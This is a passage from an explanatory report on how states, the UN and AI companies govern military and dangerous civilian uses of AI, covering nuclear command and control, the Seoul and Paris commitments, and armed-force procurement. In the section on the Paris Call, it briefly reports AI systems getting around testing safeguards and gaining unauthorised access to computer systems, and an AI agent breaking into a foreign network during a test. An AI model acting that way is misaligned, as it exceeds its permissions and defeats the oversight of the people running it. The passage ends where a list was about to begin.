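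Regional groups have also adopted their own texts. NATO adopted principles of responsible use in 2021 and revised its AI strategy in 2024, and the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations issued a joint statement in 2025. France added the Paris Declaration on human control in AI-enabled weapons at its AI summit that year. Some governments complained to the Secretary-General that so many initiatives could fragment discussion of the subject, and that the outcomes didn't reflect the views of every state concerned.

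None of the texts below is a treaty. The table compares what a supporting state takes on, including under the two nuclear texts.

| Text | Support | What it asks of a state |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | More than 50 states, led by the United States; not China or Russia | Legal review, senior oversight, testing, training, auditable methods and a way to switch systems off |
| REAIM Call to Action (2023) | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Development of national strategies and principles |
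| REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | More detailed principles, including human control over nuclear weapons |
| US–China statement (2024) | The two presidents | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Resolution 79/239 (2024) | 165 votes in committee, 2 against | Respect for existing law; encouragement to study risks and share knowledge |
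| Resolution 80/58 (2025) | 167 votes, 5 against | Nothing beyond an invitation to three days of talks |
| Resolution 80/23 (2025) | 118 votes, 9 against, 44 abstentions | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any AI in them |
| A Coruña text (2026) | About 35 states; not the United States or China | Further voluntary principles for responsible use |

The texts that require the least of states have the widest support. The Political Declaration has the most practical content for an army that uses decision-support software, but fewer than a third of UN members had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Resolution 80/58 called for a meeting, and five-sixths of UN members voted for it. The comparison is a little unfair because a government has to decide to endorse a declaration, whereas every UN member automatically has a vote on a resolution. Even so, the 171 votes of October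 2026 are not evidence that 171 governments would accept the declaration's measures.

### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, people and communications that a government uses to detect an attack and respond to it. Satellites and radars look for missile launches, analysts judge whether a warning is real, and a leader decides how to respond and sends orders to the crews. AI could be used at any of these steps, most plausibly in detecting launches and assessing warnings, which involve a lot of data and allow very little time.

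A promise that a human will decide therefore does not prevent AI from influencing the decision. If software reports an incoming attack with high confidence and a president has ten minutes to respond, the president makes the decision, but almost everything the president knows about the attack has come from the software. Klare reports that many experts, including former military officers, fear that false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch in this way.

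AI might also help a leader dismiss a false alarm. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat who spoke at a forum in New York in November 2026, accepted that it could identify threats more accurately. But he worried that faster processing would leave less time to deliberate and calm a crisis, according to *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026). He added that governments would have to interpret the behaviour of complex software as well as the intentions of other states. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether leaders use the time AI saves to think, or instead build plans that assume a faster response.

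States have made three promises about this, and they differ in how much of the chain they cover:

- The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, who met in Lima in November 2024, covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- The United States, the United Kingdom and France went further in 2022. They committed themselves to human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" such a decision, which should include at least some early warning.
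- Resolution 80/23, which Mexico proposed in 2025, covers the command, control and communications systems themselves. In it, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of them until states eliminate nuclear weapons altogether.

The Lima statement is the narrowest, and it appeared in the two governments' accounts of a meeting rather than in a signed agreement. It still matters because China had not joined the 2022 commitment. The US had also changed its public position. An early version of the Political Declaration contained the 2022 wording on nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 version left it out.

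Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against resolution 80/23: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, did not. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against it. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* called the opposition and abstentions of nuclear-armed states and their allies a sign of "grave danger".

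At least three of the opponents, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, probably weren't voting to let machines launch missiles, because they had already promised human control in wording close to the resolution's. Klare links the US vote to the country's wider resistance to international controls on AI. That explanation doesn't fit France and the United Kingdom, which neither opposed resolution 80/58 nor abstained on it when the Assembly voted the same day.

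They probably objected to something specific to the nuclear text. Two likely reasons are that the Assembly made a demand about systems that nuclear powers keep secret and believe they alone should design, and that it tied this demand to the elimination of nuclear weapons, which none of them expects soon. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from India's Observer Research Foundation, similarly finds that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons limit the resolution.

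That divide appeared again on 4 December 2026, when the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference by calling on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of their weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). The parties specifically mentioned early-warning systems, which the Lima statement did not.

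All these promises are hard to verify. Nuclear powers don't let outsiders inspect their command systems, and an inspector would learn little from seeing that a human has to turn a key. It would be more useful to know what information the human sees beforehand, where it comes from, and whether anyone checks it against a separate source. A government could explain this in general terms without revealing secrets. Doing so would be a reasonable confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the chance of conflict through misunderstanding.

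### What the texts mean for companies

A company that supplies military AI has no direct duties under any of these texts. In resolution 79/239, the Assembly acknowledged the private sector's help in understanding the risks and encouraged states to include companies in their exchanges. It also invited companies to send their views to the Secretary-General. The annex to his report includes twelve civil society groups and three academic or research bodies, but only one company, Microsoft.

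That is a poor response from an industry that armed forces depend on so heavily. It is also a missed opportunity, because many governments told the Secretary-General that they wanted companies to take part in future discussions, though they stressed that only states should make the decisions. Some wanted national regulation to ensure that private firms comply with international law.

The resolution also leaves a gap for makers of general-purpose models. It covers the design and development of military AI but expressly excludes AI in the civilian domain. Claude, for example, was built as a civilian product and later became part of Maven. It is unclear whether the resolution covers the training of such a model or only its use once an army has bought it. Guterres urged governments to examine the blurring line between civilian AI and its possible military uses.

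The Political Declaration affects companies indirectly. A defence ministry can't audit a model's methods and data unless its supplier documents them, so a government that takes the declaration seriously will have to require this documentation in its contracts, along with testing after every significant update. Developers of closed commercial models may find these demands awkward, because details of training data are among the things they most want to keep secret.

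The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an expert body that grew out of the first REAIM summit, published *Responsible by Design* in 2025. The report's central recommendation is to build legal and ethical responsibility into a system from the start, instead of relying on a check at the end.

In a targeting platform, this could mean that every entry shows the date a person last verified it, and that the software won't rank a building for attack if that date is too old. Such a feature is much easier to plan early than to add once several databases feed the system. It might have drawn attention to the school in Minab. Palantir disclaims responsibility for the underlying data, so the customer would probably have to ask for the feature.

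### Is the UN the right place?

One argument for UN talks is that every state has a seat in the General Assembly, including those that will never build military AI but may have it used against them. Guterres has observed that governments have mostly discussed the subject elsewhere, and smaller states often have no part in writing the texts those meetings produce. Pakistan told the First Committee in October 2026 that armed forces were already using AI to identify targets, and that AI could make existing problems worse without human control. PressAfrik reports that the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, also insisted on human control.

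The United States replied that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain". It has made similar arguments in the Security Council. The Council held its first formal debate on AI in July 2023 and another on AI and international security in September 2025. At the Council's debate in September 2026, the US representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

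The American objection to the UN as a forum has merit. Few UN members have much military AI, so a majority could easily vote to restrict it without giving anything up. A small group of capable armed forces might agree on something more useful, such as how to warn each other when an automated system malfunctions. But the United States also declined to endorse the A Coruña text, which was voluntary and separate from the UN, and this suggests that the forum is not the main problem.

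Russia voted against both resolutions on military AI. In 2026 it sponsored its own UN resolution on AI, which expressly excludes military uses, and a committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Russia seems willing to have the Assembly discuss AI, but not its military uses. Some states told the Secretary-General that the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was the best forum for military AI too. Russia can block decisions in that group but not in the Assembly. Other states said that the group's mandate is too narrow and that many countries don't belong to the convention.

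China's position is harder to judge because it asks for cooperation at the UN but has not endorsed the last two REAIM texts. Its support for limits has therefore required little of it so far. The organisers of the structured dialogue could test that support by asking China to say which of the Political Declaration's measures it already follows and to publish its rules for legal review and testing.

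Guterres has also proposed that regional organisations develop their own transparency and confidence-building measures. Neighbours could tell each other which military functions they have automated, or set up a hotline for incidents involving AI, without waiting for most of the world or the United States to agree. This would do little about Maven, because the states most exposed to American targeting are rarely in a regional organisation with the United States. It might do more between states that share a disputed border, where a misread sensor could start a fight neither government wanted.

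## What have governments and companies promised about dangerous uses of civilian AI?

Governments and leading AI companies have promised to test the most capable civilian models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Companies have also promised to publish how they will respond to what they find, and to hold back a model they cannot make safe enough. All these international promises are voluntary. Unlike the UN resolutions on military AI, several of them were signed by the companies themselves.

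### The first promises

On 30 October 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies published a Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It lists eleven actions, and these bear most directly on security:

- Developers test their systems before and after release, including by red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make a system do harm. The code tells them to look for ways a model could make CBRN weapons easier to develop, including for groups that are not states. It also names offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and disinformation.
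- After release, they watch for misuse and share what they learn with governments and other developers.
- They protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and from their own staff. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
- They develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks.

The G7 did not appoint anyone to check compliance. In 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, began publishing companies' answers to a questionnaire about the code. The answers make companies easier to compare, but they are self-reported.

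The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two days after the code came out. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The summit's most practical result came on the second day, when Western governments and several allies agreed with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft to test new models before and after release. This agreement left out China, one of the two leading AI powers. China was not invited to the more sensitive talks that day, according to Prothom Alo's *UN chief leads calls for ‘united’ response to AI threats*.

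### What companies signed in Seoul

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, and a few more joined later. The first sixteen included nearly all the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling it a "world first" for so many companies from different parts of the globe to agree to the same commitments.

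Each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it
- explain how it would choose and apply measures to stay below those thresholds
- set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy the model at all
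- keep improving its ability to do these things, and make named roles inside the company responsible for them
- tell the public how it was carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or give away disproportionately sensitive commercial information
- explain how outsiders such as governments and academics take part in the process, if they do

The companies also agreed to publish a safety framework, the policy that contains these thresholds and procedures, before the next summit in February 2025.

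The promise not to develop or deploy a model is the strongest in any of the texts discussed here. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the commitments refer only to "severe risks" without specifying which ones. In a separate statement in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds. One of their examples was a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit.

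### How far companies have kept their word

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with a published framework in March 2025. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories, though one of the ten, Elon Musk's xAI, had published only a draft. Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai were among the signatories that missed the deadline.

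It is much harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a safety document for it until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Both sides could cite the text, because the companies had promised transparency without agreeing on what they would publish or when.

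A company can also rewrite its framework. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set conditions for doing so, including that it publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The provision weakens the promise when competition makes it hardest to keep, although a company that holds back alone may achieve little.

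Boulanin and colleagues found that the major companies' efforts to manage risk had been inconsistent and that their openness about those efforts varied. They consider this a collective action problem, which governments would have to solve by setting minimum standards for all companies. In their consultations, smaller companies commonly said that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority and that they felt much less equipped than the large developers to deal with them. The Seoul commitments were not written for small firms or university laboratories that build specialised models for designing proteins or chemicals, though such developers may matter more for some weapons risks than companies that build chatbots.

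### Paris and New Delhi: security moves down the agenda

France renamed the third meeting, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. The organisers wanted to discuss AI's benefits and its effects on work, culture and the environment as well as catastrophic risk. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI pioneer, had led an international scientific report on AI safety for the summit series, but the organisers did not invite him to present it in the official programme. Bruun and colleagues add that companies had no clear opportunity there to report on their Seoul commitments.

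The Paris summit statement contained no shared thresholds. Its signatories wrote only that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there", referring to Bletchley and Seoul, in the text reproduced by Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*. Sixty-two states signed, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. US Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, a critical commentary by Olson, reports that the British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance.

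Some researchers who had long criticised the focus on advanced AI welcomed the change. They thought the summit finally gave attention to harms that people were already experiencing, such as bias and models that work poorly outside the English-speaking world. That is a fair argument for a wider agenda, but it doesn't explain why governments let the work on thresholds lapse, since one summit could have dealt with both.

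India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. This time the United States signed the declaration, but it said little about security except that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* reports that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed it. The endorsers also supported a voluntary "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of technical tools, tests and good practices.

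Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said at the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that American support for the summit's text showed how little it required of companies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was more positive. He calls the commitments "not completely inconsequential" in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) and urges countries to turn them into binding law. Kak's reading fits the security passages better, because a government could endorse them without changing what it does. The next summit will take place in Geneva in 2027.

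### The Paris Call of November 2026

Security returned to the agenda within months, mainly because of what AI systems had done. On 22 September 2026, 20 countries noted in a joint statement at the UN that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The signatories included Canada, Finland, Germany, Norway, South Africa and Türkiye. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that they asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain levels of capability. Their proposal goes well beyond anything the summits had produced.

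French President Emmanuel Macron then brought together leaders and AI executives on 9 November, partly by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the first signatories:

| Group | First signatories |
|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
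| Civil society and research groups | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

The developers promised to disclose the known capabilities, limits and risks of their advanced models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build in ways to interrupt them. They also agreed to create a common evaluation framework with governments and researchers. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the framework will focus especially on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The signatories plan to publish non-sensitive results in a public repository in a standard format, and to strengthen early warning of serious incidents. Governments said they would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

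The repository could be the most useful part because companies now publish test results in their own formats, which makes it hard to compare how much two models would help an attacker. Independent evaluation would also make false or careless claims easier to expose, if the evaluators get enough access and time.

China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting. The leaders of the United Kingdom and Japan also took part, but neither country is on the list above, though Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as an endorser. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He also argued that companies should have to accept the principles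 to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

The French announcement gave no timetable for carrying out the commitments and no penalty for breaking them, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out. The signatories also set no common limit on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text lacks means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, did not object to its contents but told Global News that voluntary standards had not worked before. Even the Seoul promise, which had a deadline, was not met on time, which supports his point. Macron's idea of tying market access to the principles would answer much of this criticism, but it would need legislation.

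### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN has created two civilian bodies that include countries with no frontier developers. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in early 2026, on the Secretary-General's recommendation. Its job is to assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming, without telling governments what to do. Governments, companies and others meet at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to compare approaches.

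The panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026. According to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*, the panel warned of harm to users' mental health, of AI's "potential use as a destructive tool", and of the difficulty of controlling the technology. In a later paper, the panel stressed the value of testing models in local languages. One member, Vukosi Marivate, said that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. This could also matter for security, because a model that understands a language poorly may be worse at recognising a dangerous request in it.

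The first Global Dialogue also took place in July, in Geneva. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI. A plan raised there for countries in a region to share specialised AI chips remains a proposal, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. The Dialogue exists for discussion, so its main result so far is that many more governments are involved.

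The exclusion of military AI from both mandates goes back to the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly adopted the terms of both bodies without a vote, which would probably have been impossible if their work had covered weapons programmes that governments keep secret.

Under the exclusion, the scientists can examine whether a commercial model would help a criminal attack a power grid, but not how an army uses the same model to plan such an attack, even if the technical evidence is nearly identical.

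### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on states to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it to have "independent and credible oversight". Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that he suggested countries start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime, cross-border reporting of serious incidents and basic requirements for oversight.

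The proposed framework, which is not a treaty, would help countries build their own safety institutions, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. Many of them have very little to build on. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports these figures and says organisers kept military uses off the agenda.

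Neither the United States nor China had publicly committed to the plan when Berliner Zeitung published its report, though a senior US diplomat and Chinese experts were expected at the meeting in Bridgetown. Their earlier statements are the best indication of how the two countries will respond.

President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he has called warnings that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. That month he also hosted American technology executives who agreed to a voluntary safety code. His government therefore accepts that companies should make promises, but wants them to do so at home. It seems unlikely to accept independent international oversight within a year.

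China has asked for limits and close cooperation, and in 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to complement the UN's work. It might well support a framework that gives developing countries access to technology and leaves supervision to each government. It is less clear whether China would let foreign experts test its models. It did not join the Paris Call. Berliner Zeitung has reported that the two powers are setting up an AI hotline, which would be a modest confidence-building measure outside these forums.

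Guterres leaves office at the end of December and said he would recommend the framework to his successor as a priority. He set the deadline himself, and states are not obliged to meet it.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Two older treaties already prohibit some of the worst possible uses of civilian AI. The Biological Weapons Convention bars states from developing or keeping biological agents for hostile purposes, "whatever their origin or method of production", so it would cover an AI-designed virus made as a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals intended for use as weapons, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

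The conventions differ greatly in how well they can detect violations. The chemical treaty has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose routine checks rely heavily on lists of known chemicals and the factories that handle them. AI could suggest a toxic molecule that isn't on any list. Using it as a weapon would still be illegal, but inspectors would have less reason to look for it. The OPCW held a global conference on AI in Morocco in 2024, and its scientific advisers have since set up a temporary working group that is studying how AI could help inspectors as well as attackers.

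The biological treaty has no inspectorate. Its members have spent several years discussing a permanent scientific advisory body, which could follow developments in AI. In September 2025, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The proposal fits poorly with his rejection of global AI governance a year later. Verification has also long been difficult because legitimate vaccine research and weapons research can use the same equipment and organisms. Software might spot suspicious patterns in trade or scientific data, but inspectors would still need permission to visit laboratories.

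Neither convention regulates AI models. The biological treaty binds states, so a developer whose chatbot explains how to grow a pathogen is not in breach of it. But each state must prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also requires every state to have laws that stop non-state groups from acquiring CBRN weapons. A government could reasonably treat these duties as grounds for requiring developers to test their models, but neither the treaty nor the resolution mentions AI, and states have not agreed to read them that way.

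### Cyberattacks

UN members discussed cyber security in an open-ended working group until 2025. In its final report, adopted by consensus, they recognised that AI had made malicious activity easier, for example by generating malware and deepfakes. They also agreed that the security of AI systems and their training data was important. The European Union and several developing countries wanted to give AI threats priority. The United States and Israel opposed discussing them in depth because they considered the subject outside the mandates of the group and its successor, according to *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder*.

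That successor is a permanent body called the Global Mechanism. In a UN transcript, one speaker argued that it should take up AI because most states had felt left out of recent debates, which tended to be transatlantic or about a race between the most advanced powers. *AI In Cyber* suggests that no new mandate is necessary, since the UN's existing norms apply to how states behave, whatever tools they use.

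The norms work well enough when a government uses AI to attack a hospital in another country, but less well when an AI agent breaks into a foreign network during a company's test and no government intended it. Under the norms, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for such attacks, but a government may not know about a private test until afterwards. The incident reporting in the Paris Call is better suited to this case, at least for the companies that signed.

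### Gaps between the institutions

Existing promises cover influence operations least well. Just before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake audio recording appeared in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. It spread widely while the media were not supposed to discuss the election, and he lost. Boulanin and colleagues note that its effect on the result is still disputed. About 20 technology companies promised in February 2024 to help detect and label deceptive AI content, but their accord concerned that year's elections.

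The G7 code covers disinformation, while the evaluations planned under the Paris Call concentrate on cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. No treaty body deals with disinformation as the OPCW does with chemical weapons. Yet the experts polled by SIPRI and UNODA were more worried about political misuse than about cyber or physical attacks. Governments are unlikely to agree on a rule, because they disagree about where persuasion becomes interference and many conduct influence operations themselves.

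Several institutions share responsibility for the other dangers. If a terrorist group used a civilian model to plan a chemical attack, the developer would have records of the conversations, national police would investigate, and the OPCW could help identify the chemical. The UN's scientific panel might discuss the case in a later report. But none of the international bodies could order the developer to change the model or to tell other developers how the group got past its safeguards.

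Compensation is just as unclear. In Bridgetown, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that her government should buy AI only if it comes with a switch to turn it off. A small country acting alone may struggle to get a large supplier to accept that condition. The governments that signed the Paris Call have promised to clarify liability for large-scale harm across borders, but a hack of one bank may not count as large-scale.

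## How do national armed forces control the AI they buy?

Armed forces control the AI they buy through legal reviews of new weapons, internal directives, testing and contracts with suppliers. Only the legal review is required by treaty. The other controls are national policy, which a defence ministry can usually rewrite by itself. The Pentagon rewrote much of its own policy in 2026. Civilian regulation adds little. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts military systems.

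### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". In practice, government lawyers look at what the weapon does, how it performed in tests and how the armed forces plan to use it. The protocol doesn't require states to publish anything.

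*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI study (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), calls these reviews a potentially potent safeguard but notes that the protocol leaves its key terms undefined. It is unclear whether a recognition model becomes "new" each time engineers retrain it, and which software counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. A government could conclude that a platform like Maven needs no review because it does not fire weapons itself, even though it can influence thousands of strikes.

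China, Russia and the United Kingdom are parties to the protocol, while the United States, India and Israel are not. The Pentagon reviews weapons under its own rules and has been trying to speed up the reviews. In a September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems, Hegseth told lawyers to generally finish reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials must also use clearances and test results from other services, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

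Sharing reviews makes sense for identical equipment but is riskier for software, because two units may run different versions of the same product. The memorandum partly addresses this by requiring a new safety review when a material change creates a new risk.

### Directive 3000.09 and the American AI strategy

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designs to leave commanders and operators an appropriate level of human judgment over the use of force. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before troops receive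 it.

The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as an official told Breaking Defense in 2023. It also has no specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system itself. That would put a platform such as Maven clearly under the directive's tests and approvals.

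On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no new version was public by early December. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends using the update to tighten definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". A yearly review suits a technology that changes this quickly, but it also gives each administration a regular chance to loosen the rules.

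The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April but did not publish the new version, so the latest one the public can read dates from 2018. Bloomberg journalists who read the revision said it describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The drafters thought the speed of war might require completely autonomous systems, but they warned of serious moral and legal dilemmas and added material on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is compatible with the doctrine because it describes a possible future.

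The January 2026 AI strategy affects suppliers more directly because it gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" clauses into AI contracts, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a vendor's summary. Such a clause lets the armed forces use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the clause. The best argument for it is that legislators and courts, rather than companies, should set the limits on a country's soldiers. But a use can be lawful in principle even if nobody has tested the model for it.

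In the June memorandum, Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

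According to GovCIO Media, the January strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirements that slow the delivery of AI, except those set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, provides the best public evidence on whether projects follow Pentagon policy. For a report published on 14 October 2026, it surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

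Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The tenets also come from a 2021 memo rather than a binding instruction. The staffing shortage is harder to excuse because it concerns the whole department. By February, the division that helps projects apply the tenets had filled only three of its 10 posts, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

### Britain, NATO and China

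The British equivalent is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. It applies to every defence project that includes AI, so officials can apply it to a target-ranking tool without first deciding whether the tool is a weapon. Each command has also named a senior officer for responsible AI. Goussac and Boulanin (February 2026) cite version 1.1 of the directive, from November 2024.

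They found less about how these duties fit into British purchasing. The ministry's 2024 procurement model limits equipment programmes to five years and digital ones to three, but it doesn't explicitly set out how officials should apply the commitments on responsible AI within those limits. The ministry also plans a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which should cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from hours to minutes. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* briefly mentions a Financial Times report that Britain may let AI choose targets, but that is too little evidence to establish a change of policy.

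NATO's AI principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. Goussac and Boulanin compared nine sets of military AI principles, including NATO's 2024 strategy. Reliability and safety were the most common theme, and a separate principle on the role of humans was the least common.

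NATO leaves each ally to turn the principles into rules for its own forces. But NATO has bought a version of Maven, so it has to turn the principles into contract terms itself.

China's public statements sound stricter than American ones. In a 2021 position paper, it called for weapons to remain under human control. In 2022, it proposed that the CCW talks ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, act without human control throughout a mission, cannot be stopped by anyone, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed human expectations. If the ban applied only to weapons with all five features, it would cover almost nothing that an army would want to build.

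China's leadership has pushed its armed forces to adopt AI quickly. In 2017, Xi Jinping called for faster "intelligentisation", which means building AI and other new technologies into a joint force. Goussac and Boulanin describe a strategy of "multidomain precision warfare", in which AI helps the forces attack weak points in US systems, such as satellite links and supply lines.

China must carry out Article 36 reviews, but it has not published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09 or JSP 936 that would show what a supplier must prove. It may well have internal controls, since Chinese commanders have their own reasons to distrust unreliable software, but outsiders can't check whether those controls match what Chinese diplomats say.

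### What a supplier has to show at each stage

Goussac and Boulanin argue that procurement is where governments can turn general principles into specific duties for suppliers. For AI, the stages often overlap and repeat. Suppose an army wants software that finds armoured vehicles in drone footage. Their recommendations, together with some existing American and British practice, would lead to roughly this process:

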